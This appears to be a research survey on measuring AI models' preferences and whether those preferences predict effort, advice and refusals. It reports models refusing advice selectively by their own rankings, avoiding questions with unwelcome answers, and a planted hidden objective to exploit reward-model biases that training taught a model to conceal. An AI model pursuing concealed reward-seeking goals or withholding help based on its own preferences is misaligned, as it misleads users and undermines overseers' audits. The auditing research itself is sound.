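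The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to small differences. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. One life in Japan then has the same utility as e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, lives in the United States. If a were 0.25, the same difference in b would give a rate of about 100 to 1. An extreme exchange rate can therefore mean that the model responds strongly to the country, or that it responds weakly to the number of lives. GPT-4o might never have to compare ten lives with one in this way outside the experiment.

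Training can change these stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using language models and census data, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model had to write its choice of task on the first line and then start that task.

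Anthropic has also reported revealed task preferences in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover only Claude models and five task properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

**Tedious tasks.** The first experiment offered two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A simple preference for short answers would affect both kinds, so Wang and colleagues compared them at equal output length. They fitted

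P(shorter version chosen) = σ(a + b · log₂ T)

where T is the number of tokens in the shorter version, then averaged the curve over the range of lengths that each model produced. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious.

The difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general intelligence index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't reason, though the second correlation could be chance (p = 0.10).

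Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a wish to avoid errors would produce a similar pattern. The prompt told the models not to show any working, and each extra number to convert is another chance to make a mistake, whereas an extra metaphor has no right answer. A task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word repeatedly, would help separate the two explanations.

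**Types of question.** In the second experiment, each model chose 900 times which of two questions to answer. The questions came from a set of 180 from Quora, in nine categories, and 20 synthetic ones that the researchers call "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write essays on any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B write questions that could have prompted those essays.

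Nearly every model ranked leisure questions first, followed by requests to explain a concept and to fix a problem. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements came last. The gap between a model's highest and lowest category was typically over 600 Elo points. A 600-point gap is about 3.5 units of Bradley-Terry utility (one unit is about 174 Elo points), which means that the model picks the preferred category 97% of the time. The models largely agreed, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between their category scores.

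The leisure result is confounded because a language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the others. The pipeline imitated Quora's casual style, but the synthetic questions may still have been clearer or more familiar in wording, and the same study finds that models prefer well-written questions. Synthetic questions about everyday problems would have shown whether the subject or the authorship mattered, but the experiment didn't include any.

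**Unwelcome answers.** Wang and colleagues then had each language model label 514 questions by 15 features. They used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column converts these effects into the chance that a language model picks a question over an otherwise identical one with the lowest level of the feature.

| Feature | Effect (Elo) | Chance of being picked |
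|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues describe this as covert sycophancy, and suggest that training against open flattery may have hidden the tendency rather than removed it. The data do not establish this explanation. A model that picks the other question has not flattered anyone, and might answer the unwelcome one honestly if it had no alternative.

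The labels are also a weak point. The models agreed only moderately on which questions had unwelcome answers, and the effect was stronger with each model's own labels than with the majority's. Wang and colleagues take this as support, since a model avoids the questions it rates as uncomfortable. But a model could apply the label and avoid the question because of some other property, such as a sensitive subject. Controlled pairs of questions would be better evidence. For example, "Is 40 too old to take up the violin?" and "Is 40 too old to become a professional footballer?" have the same form, but only the second has a disappointing answer.

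**Paid work.** The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional work, and made 720 comparisons between sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest, and real estate ranked lowest. Models agreed less here, with a median correlation of 0.53 between their sector scores. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens to save money, but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

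According to the prompt, some tasks had reference files, which the model would receive later, but the model was to begin at once. Models may therefore have avoided tasks that depended heavily on the missing files. If such tasks were more common in real estate, the ranking would partly reflect how easy each task was to start.

**Position bias and coherence.** Some models' choices depended more on order than on content. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 Elo towards the first option, which multiplies the odds of picking it by 257. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 Elo towards the second option. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

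Wang and colleagues correct the utilities for position bias but count cycles in the raw choices. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that had a strong position bias. On the GDPval tasks, it was only −0.25 among the 13 models left after this exclusion, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a circular choice is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the choices, but position bias can hide a stable preference, so the raw cycle rate is a poor guide to whether a model has one.

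The paper doesn't report how well the utilities predict held-out choices. The design would also limit such a test, because the 200 Quora questions are split into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each category, and the models compared questions only within a group. One can rank the categories by averaging over the groups, but can't directly rank two questions from different groups, for much the same reason that a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

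### Do some preferences have no source in training?

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, and users pay for it, so an aversion to it seems to go against the developers' interests. The preferred leisure questions have little to do with coding or troubleshooting, which training rewards heavily. There is also no obvious reason for a model to avoid real estate.

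This shows at most that the developers probably didn't intend the preferences. Nobody intended ChatGPT's goblins either, but OpenAI traced them to a reward signal. No cause is evident here partly because Wang and colleagues had no access to the training records of the 20 models.

Pretraining is another likely source. People often write that sorting lists is dull, but seldom complain about inventing metaphors. A model trained on their text could acquire the same preferences before anyone trains it with rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models to compare, so they can't tell whether a preference arose in pretraining or later. They also had no human comparison group. If people make the same choices, imitation becomes a more plausible explanation.

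An investigator could test this using models from a developer that publishes its intermediate versions. Offering the same choices after pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples and after each round of reinforcement learning would show when the aversion to tedious tasks first appears. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the investigator would have to infer their preferences from the probabilities they assign to "A" and "B" instead of from completed tasks.

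### Reading utilities from logits

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use those probabilities directly. They end the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the next token is the choice. A model gives each token i a logit u_i and picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

where τ is the sampling temperature. Economists use the same formula for people who add random noise to the utility of each option and then pick the highest total. The logits take the place of the utilities. With τ = 1, the log-odds of A over B are simply u_A − u_B, so one run of an open-weight model gives a number that would otherwise take many repeated choices to estimate.

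The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any question with lettered answers. If a model has to choose between "A: 2 + 2 = 4" and "B: 2 + 2 = 5", the gap between the logits reflects the model's arithmetic rather than a preference, even if we call the gap a utility. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether the choices behave like preferences before interpreting them.

The researchers tested 12 models, five of them through repeated sampling because their developers keep the logits private. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. To remove position bias, the researchers swapped the labels and averaged the log-odds, as in the three-task example.

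All 12 models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts. Cycles were rare, though Claude Haiku 4.5 failed about 14% of the tests for them. The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. Given two identical portfolios, several almost always picked the same label. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed the odds between those two. The index for this test is

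2 / (1 + e^|D|)

where D is the change in log-odds, so a score of 1 means no change. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. The order of a model's preferences is therefore fairly stable, but their strength depends on what else is on the menu. This matters for any method that interprets the size of a utility difference, including exchange rates.

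To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio's value is

V = μ − β_risk · (s² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, s is the standard deviation and β_risk is the model's aversion to risk. A second number, κ, converts value into logits:

u_A − u_B = κ · (V_A − V_B)

A regression on many pairs gives both numbers. Suppose portfolio A has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. B's return is 4 points higher, but its s² + μ² is 864 higher (1,000 versus 136). A model is therefore indifferent between them if its β_risk is 4/864, or about 0.0046. According to the fitted values, Qwen3 14B (β_risk = 0.003) would pick B about 71% of the time, and Ministral 3 8B (0.011) would pick A about 63% of the time. All 12 models were averse to risk, and the largest estimate of β_risk was nearly four times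 the smallest.

The researchers also checked whether the method could recover an attitude they had trained into a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce the logit gaps implied by a chosen β_risk, then estimated β_risk from new pairs of portfolios.

| Installed value | Recovered value | Standard error | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 13% |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 1.3% |

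The recovered values are close to the installed ones. Buchanan and Foster claim that both installed values lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the intervals implied by their own standard errors contain neither value. The first interval ends at about 0.000093. The differences are small in practical terms, and they suggest that fine-tuning didn't reproduce the target exactly or that the estimates are slightly biased.

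The test is also easy, because training adjusted the same logit gaps that the method reads, on the same kind of question and with the same formula for value. Success shows that the estimation works when its assumptions hold. A risk attitude that a model learned from millions of unrelated comparisons may not follow this formula, or may change when the question isn't about portfolios. Buchanan and Foster also limit their claim to the choice a model makes before it reasons, so the results may not apply to a model that reasons at length before investing.

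### Separating preferences from planning

A choice may also be a poor guide to preference because the model failed to foresee its consequences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies games in which this is likely. In one, two players receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.5 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. The player loses 0.5 tokens for each one contributed, so a selfish player should contribute nothing if only one round is played.

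Now suppose there are two rounds and the other player copies the first player's previous move. A selfish player who plans ahead contributes in the first round, because losing 0.5 now earns 0.8 later. A player who values both payoffs equally also contributes, even without planning ahead. The two differ only in the last round, when the selfish player contributes nothing. A selfish player who doesn't plan ahead contributes nothing in either round.

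Abels and colleagues fit preferences and planning together. Apart from a constant scale, the utility of an outcome is

U = θ_m · [(1 − θ_a) · X + θ_a · Y] − θ_eq · |X − Y| + θ_env · E

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's and E is an environmental benefit that neither player can spend. The weight θ_a measures altruism, from 0 for a model that values only its own payoff to 1 for one that values only its partner's. The weight θ_eq measures dislike of unequal payoffs, and can be negative. The sizes of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env add up to 1.

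Five more numbers describe how the model turns these values into moves:

- how heavily it discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one step ahead
- how reliably it picks the move with the highest value
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last move
- how often it picks a move at random

For any setting of these numbers, the method multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed moves. It then finds the range of settings that make the moves probable, giving more weight in advance to settings in which the model plans well. If selfishness and short-sightedness explain the moves equally well, the estimates of both remain uncertain.

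In the experiments, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games, with 500 scenarios each. The prompt included the partner's rule, so the models didn't have to guess it. The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of one-off choices, most of them adapted from economics and psychology, and fitted the same utility function to the answers.

Without instructions about what to value, the models appeared much less generous in the games than in the one-off choices. All three weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but in the games this weight, θ_a, was close to zero, and the environmental weight was usually lower too. The utilities fitted to the one-off choices also predicted lower payoffs for the model in the final rounds than it earned. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because there is nothing left to plan in those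 rounds.

Abels and colleagues then instructed the models to hold 24 different sets of priorities. The estimates broadly followed these instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off choices, but did not capture finer distinctions. For example, instructions corresponding to material weights of 1/3 and 1/2 led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. Unlike an installed risk attitude, the instructions do not provide a known answer to check the estimates against, because a model may fail to follow them. A mismatch could therefore come from the model or from the method.

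Models fitted in one game also still had some ability to predict moves in the others. The researchers transferred the planning parameters along with the preferences, so the result supports the combined description of a model's behaviour but doesn't show that its preferences alone carry over.

Separating preferences from mistakes also depends on which mistakes the method accounts for. The five numbers cover short-sightedness, habit and randomness, but not misunderstanding the rules. Models instructed to care only about the environment received an average environmental weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about managing a shared resource that can collapse. They may have cared less about the environment in the second game, or misjudged how the resource would regrow, which could also lower the fitted weight.

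## Whether measured preferences predict other behaviour

A preference fitted in one game may not hold in another, so it is unclear what a measured preference predicts outside the test that produced it. Abels and colleagues point out that researchers have tested only in people whether answers to one-off choice questions predict strategic behaviour. A language model's answers may not predict what it will do. Later experiments have tested whether measured preferences affect how well a model performs, what it advises and what it refuses.

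### Promising a model an outcome it ranks highly

A model that prefers some outcomes to others might work harder when good work brings about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities for political policies and for numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

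*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, reports that the models placed a much higher value on people from sub-Saharan Africa than on people from Western Europe, and a much higher value on atheists and Muslims than on Christians.

Each model then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts, reports on the causes of an incident, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries under prompts that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three judge models, which were not shown the promise, compared the entries in both orders and decided by majority vote.

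Zhou and Ackerman ran the same procedure with other differences between the prompts. The percentages leave out ties.

| First version | Second version | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
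| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The high-ranked outcome had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort had a reliable advantage in 25 of them.

The first row means little on its own, because the models might have been unable to write any better, the judges might have been unable to tell, or the models might have ignored the sentence about the sponsor. The first two explanations are unlikely, because the same models wrote entries that the same judges preferred when the prompt included the plea for effort. The harmful outcomes are evidence against the third, because changing only that sentence lowered the quality. The interval in the first row also limits the average advantage to a few percentage points at most, compared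 with about 27 for the plea.

The plea made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, so length alone might explain why the plea worked. But when another model compared a sample of the entries feature by feature, it also found deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete recommendations in the reports, after an adjustment for length. None of these features changed reliably under the high-ranked outcomes.

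A small effect is still possible for two reasons. First, the judges declared a tie on 54% of the 8,400 main comparisons, so the win rate covers fewer than half of them. Second, when Zhou and Ackerman sorted the comparisons by the difference in utility between the two outcomes, they found no reliable trend, but the tenth with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%. If that group contains about 390 decided comparisons, its rate is nearly three standard errors above 50%. Selecting the highest of ten groups makes the result look stronger than it is, but the experiment would be worth repeating with only pairs of outcomes that differ greatly in utility. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

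### What the null result leaves open

A model may work at its usual level whatever donation is promised. Its response to the plea shows that it can do better on request, but training rewards models for following instructions, and a plea for effort is an instruction, unlike a promised donation. A translator who cares about pandas may not translate any better for a sponsor who protects them. The experiment did not include human writers, so it does not measure how much people would respond.

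In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes also involved saving lives, such as one jellyfish instead of 60 people. A model that gives full effort to any harmless request would produce the same null result whether or not it had preferences.

The models may also have treated the promise as fictional, since a sponsor who will save 1,000 people from terminal illness if an essay wins is hard to believe. The harmful outcomes did affect essay quality, so the models didn't disregard every promised consequence. But models are also trained to hold back when a request mentions harm, and they may do so whether or not they treat the harm as real. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, rather than taking them from each model's own ranking. Measuring the utilities of these outcomes on the same scale would show whether they are much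 worse than anything in the main test.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences found in choice tests are not evidence of incentives, and that preferences that look misaligned are "not necessarily a safety concern". The experiment supports the first conclusion for writing quality. Whether the second holds depends on how else a preference could affect behaviour.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

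In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested three of these ways. They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare 72 potential donation recipients, in pairs, by their positive impact on the world. Rankings computed from these comparisons closely matched the rankings the models gave directly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

In separate conversations, a simulated user had won $1,000 and asked the model which of two recipients to give it to. The model's recommendations correlated with its earlier rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among many recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

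This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears from the numbers, because the two questions are nearly the same. Someone who believes that a charity does the most good will name it in answer to both, so the answers would agree even if the model had beliefs about charities and no preferences of its own. A harder test is to have the model advise a user whose priorities differ from its preferences. In the abstract on their institute's website, Slama and colleagues describe simulated users whose priorities match or conflict with the model's preferences, and report that the model's advice still followed its own preferences.

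The refusals are harder to explain as the same question asked twice. Models often declined to choose a recipient, and the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons, saying that the donation was a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals about the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients, compared with 96% to 99% for the highest-ranked quarter. Appeals to neutrality were more common for the lower-ranked recipients. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that it depended on the recipient.

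Controversy could explain part of this pattern. A model might rank a politically divisive recipient lower and also refuse to discuss it, without the ranking causing the refusal. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causation.

Evidence that preferences predict performance is mixed. Models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, two showed no relationship, and one showed signs of the opposite. Even the clearest effect was tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Its rank correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy followed the ranking, not how much it changed.

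Slama and colleagues found no significant differences on longer tasks that required web searches or hacking exercises, but they warn that the test could easily miss small ones. The hacking exercises had 400 runs each for the preferred and the less preferred recipients. If 80% of runs succeed, chance alone moves the difference in success rate between the two groups by about 3 percentage points, which would hide an effect of 0.6 points.

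They suggest that the effects on performance may be weak either because training for helpfulness suppresses preferences that would otherwise matter, or because the rankings are learned associations that never guided behaviour much. If the first explanation is right, preferences would matter more wherever that training is weaker.

### Stated principles and actual decisions

Another way to test a measured preference is to compare what a model says about its priorities with what it decides. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then put the model into specific situations, for example in control of a car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and hit someone else. They measured the gap as

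D = | P(principle in the specific situations) − P(principle in general) |

If a model endorses sacrificing one person to save five in 90% of the general questions but swerves in only 50% of the situations, D, the difference between the two rates, is 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A large gap doesn't always mean that a model contradicts itself. In one version the car would hit two people instead of one, and someone can consistently accept the first trade and reject the second. Another general question asks whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, while the specific one tells the model to choose between two women as Peter, whose choice isn't determined by a belief about most people. Wang and colleagues add that these situations are as hypothetical as the general questions, so neither set of answers reveals a preference in the economist's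 sense.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured the gap in medical decisions. Given a patient's details, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability p that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the three actions are

- diagnose: (1 − p) · c_FP
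- rule out: p · c_FN
- defer: c_defer

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed illness. Suppose that these costs are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. A model that minimises expected cost rules out the illness when p is below 12.5%, diagnoses it when p is above 50% and defers in between. The boundaries reveal the relative costs, so Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs from the decisions. They also asked each model to report the costs it would use.

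| Model | Decisions that match its reported costs | Decisions that match the fitted costs | The same, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The reported costs describe the decisions poorly, and asking about a particular patient didn't reliably help. Most models exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Fitted costs can also match decisions that come from habit. In some conditions the models almost always deferred, and a near-zero cost for deferring would match those decisions without revealing how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

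When the prompt included a probability, even the models' own earlier estimate, the models deferred less and the fitted costs changed. Yamin and colleagues used the original costs to predict how much a correct probability would improve each set of decisions. If the costs were a stable property of the model, the predictions should have matched the improvements, but the correlation between them was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, but the refitted costs no longer gave a prediction from the original setting.

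The original costs better predicted the effect of a different instruction, which told the model what costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual improvement. A fitted preference can therefore predict behaviour after some prompt changes but not after others that look just as minor.

### Wording, order and answer format

Researchers had already encountered this problem with surveys. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that tests of whether language models share a culture's values are unreliable. Gu and colleagues cite it for inconsistent responses across prompts. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the distortions that arise when a model must pick one of two answers. A forced choice records a strong preference, a random pick and a misunderstanding in the same way. Position bias also affects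 forced choices, so Zhou and Ackerman and Slama and colleagues presented each pair in both orders.

Mahajan and colleagues measured how much the answer format matters. They had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in the abstract. They also inferred a ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. In some versions the model had to pick a side, and in others it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference". The researchers left these two answers out of the rankings.

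- When both parts forced a choice, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2.
- When only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, agreement improved markedly. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7.
- When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many models.

The second result suggests that models have some firm priorities, which were hidden when models had to answer questions on which they had no clear preference. The third is harder to interpret because many models answered "depends" to most dilemmas. That left few choices from which to build a ranking, and a ranking built from so few is noisy and unlikely to correlate with anything. But these answers also mean that many of the choices in the forced version came from models that would have declined to choose.

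The format also affects whether more capable models appear more consistent. Across 16 models, the correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58 when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract comparisons, and −0.2 (indistinguishable from zero) when neutral answers were never allowed.

Wording also has large effects on models' consumer choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model picked a premium product more than twice as often when the prompt mentioned pleasure as when it mentioned practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account had the smallest, raising the rate by 36%. People respond to similar cues, so context-dependent choices don't prove that a model has no preferences, but predictions of those choices have to take the context into account.

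Measured aversion to inequality, which seems a more basic attitude, also varies between settings and studies. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple allocation games. Most models favoured equal splits, and their fitted aversion to inequality was stronger than in similar experiments with people. Hiding the social context shifted the models' choices away from this pattern. Abels and colleagues fitted a different utility function and found that the weight on inequality was close to zero in both their one-off questions and their games. Neither estimate can be assumed to hold for language models in general.

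### Values, or a pattern in the test

Those who take coherent choices as evidence of values can point out that the rankings hold across several methods. They predict choices between new pairs, match direct rankings and, in Slama's experiments, predict advice and refusals in separate conversations where nobody told the model to act on a preference. Wang and colleagues found stable preferences even when models had to carry out the task they chose. On this view, Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect on effort, where preferences have little room to act because developers train models to work well for everyone. A model that recommends charities or allocates a budget has to favour some options over others, so its values could strongly affect those choices even if they don't improve its essays.

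Sceptics can reply that a model can rank options consistently without valuing the ones it ranks highly. As a control, Slama and colleagues had the models order the same recipients alphabetically, and the pairwise and direct rankings had correlations of at least 0.999. When asked about impact or preference, the models may likewise only be applying a criterion, in this case how good each option would sound to a reader. This would explain why the rankings predict advice, which calls for the same evaluation, but largely fail to predict the quality of work, which doesn't. It would also explain why the inferred priorities change when a prompt adds a probability or allows "depends" as an answer.

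The sceptical account fits the performance results better, but the refusals are harder to reconcile with it, because the models were supposed to give advice and withheld it more often from some recipients than from others. The case for values is weakened by the fact that almost all the successful predictions concern questions where the model must evaluate something.

An experiment to separate the two accounts would therefore need a choice in which nobody asks for an evaluation and helpfulness doesn't favour either option. For example, an agent could order printer paper for an office from one of two shops. The paper, price and delivery time are the same, but each shop's web page mentions that it gives part of its profits to a cause, one from the top of the model's fitted ranking and the other from the bottom. This scenario is also easier to believe than one in which a sponsor rewards essays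 by saving lives.

If the ranking reflects values that guide the agent's actions, the agent should buy more often from the shop with the higher-ranked cause, especially when the difference in utility is large. Raising that shop's price would show how much of the office's money the agent will spend on its preference. If the ranking appears only in the test format, the causes should not affect which shop the agent chooses, even at equal prices.

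The agent might also favour a cause because it guesses that the office would approve, so the office's files should show the opposite priorities in half of the trials. To test for a causal link, the researchers could fine-tune copies of the model on "A or B" questions until the ranking of some causes reverses, without training on any purchases. If purchases then follow the new ranking against the office's priorities, that would be strong evidence that the agent acts on its values. If they follow the office's priorities regardless of the ranking, the agent is serving its user.

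## Tests on models whose trained objective is known

If researchers reverse a model's ranking of charities, they know what a method for finding preferences should report. They can check the method on other preferences in the same way by planting an objective in the model. This check is impossible with an ordinary model because its preferences aren't known in advance.

In two small tests of this kind, researchers recovered a known toxicity reward and installed risk attitudes, but in both they knew what sort of preference to look for. Someone examining a new model doesn't know whether to look for toxicity, risk aversion or something else.

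### Planting an aim instead of a habit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a particular objective and asked teams who knew nothing about it to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model had information that reward models score highly, even if users would dislike it. They count a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including settings absent from training.

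A model that puts chocolate in recipes because training rewarded chocolate has only a habit. If a model with the planted objective reads that reward models like the word "riveting", it should start using that word too. To get the objective and not just a set of habits, Marks and colleagues trained the model in four steps:

1. **Inventing biases.** They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor.
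2. **Teaching the model about them.** Another model wrote 522,670 documents, including news articles, blog posts and company memos, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered the biases. After training on these documents, the model gave the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about them an average probability of 90%, up from 42%.
3. **Demonstrating 47 of the biases.** The researchers told the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each answer in a private scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, removed answers to which any of the other five biases could apply, and fine-tuned the model on the rest.
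4. **Reinforcing the behaviour and hiding the reason.** Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for acting on the same 47 biases and heavily penalised any mention of reward-model errors. A quarter of the prompts tried to make the model reveal its objective.

The model discussed the biases in 39% of its answers to such prompts after the third step, and in 3% after the fourth.

The five held-out biases included adding a colour word to answers in Spanish, leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment, and ending a poem with extra verses about the poem. The table shows how often the model acted on a bias when it had the opportunity.

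| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The held-out behaviours have little in common with chocolate or with each other, except that the documents describe reward models as liking them. If the model had learned only a set of separate habits, it would not have shown these behaviours too. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to do what reward models supposedly like, and used the documents to work out what that was. The model showed the held-out biases at a higher rate than the trained ones, but this doesn't mean that it preferred them, because some behaviours are easier to fit into an answer than others.

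### Other explanations for the held-out behaviours

Marks and colleagues found a few demonstrations that showed a held-out bias despite the filter, so the model might have learned the held-out biases directly. They repeated the training without the documents, and the held-out rate rose only from 17% to 20%, so the documents were responsible for most of the increase. But the model trained without documents also learned the trained biases less well, so the documents might have made it easier to learn from demonstrations, including the contaminated ones.

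Marks and colleagues therefore ran another version that kept the documents and skipped the demonstrations. The rate of held-out biases still rose during reinforcement learning, so the contaminated demonstrations weren't necessary for the rise. It could still have happened because some answers showed both a trained and a held-out bias. Those answers earned a reward for the trained bias, and training would have reinforced the held-out one too. Most of the documents discuss only one bias, so Marks and colleagues think that if the two kinds did tend to appear together, the most likely reason is that the model associated both with pleasing reward models.

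Another possibility is that the model learned only to do whatever the fictional Oxford study describes. To test this, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models have a new bias, such as a liking for blocks of code. The model then answered a question about a different article. The researchers measured how often the answer followed the new bias, and subtracted the rate when the article attributed the same bias to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The difference was near zero in the original model and rose during the third and fourth steps, so the model responded to reward models in particular.

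This difference also rose in the models trained without documents, though by less on average, and the researchers don't know why. The evidence for a general aim is therefore good but incomplete. The aim is also far from dominant, since the finished model didn't follow the held-out biases in more than half of the answers where they applied.

### The blind game

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They first looked for anything concerning. Later, the organisers could point out the odd endings of the model's poems, which came from a held-out bias, and ask what caused them and what other behaviours had the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the endings to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the biases.

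Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts through an API. About one in 10,000 sequences in the pretraining sample contained the fictional documents. Each time in the table is how long a team took to discover that the model knew about the fictional biases.

| Team | Access | Time | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
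| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 hours, one researcher | An internal feature |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 hours (31 researcher-hours) | Odd behaviour, then an internal feature |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours (10 researcher-hours) | Odd statements by the model, then a search of the data |
| 4 | API only | Not found in over 14 hours (over 70 researcher-hours) | None |

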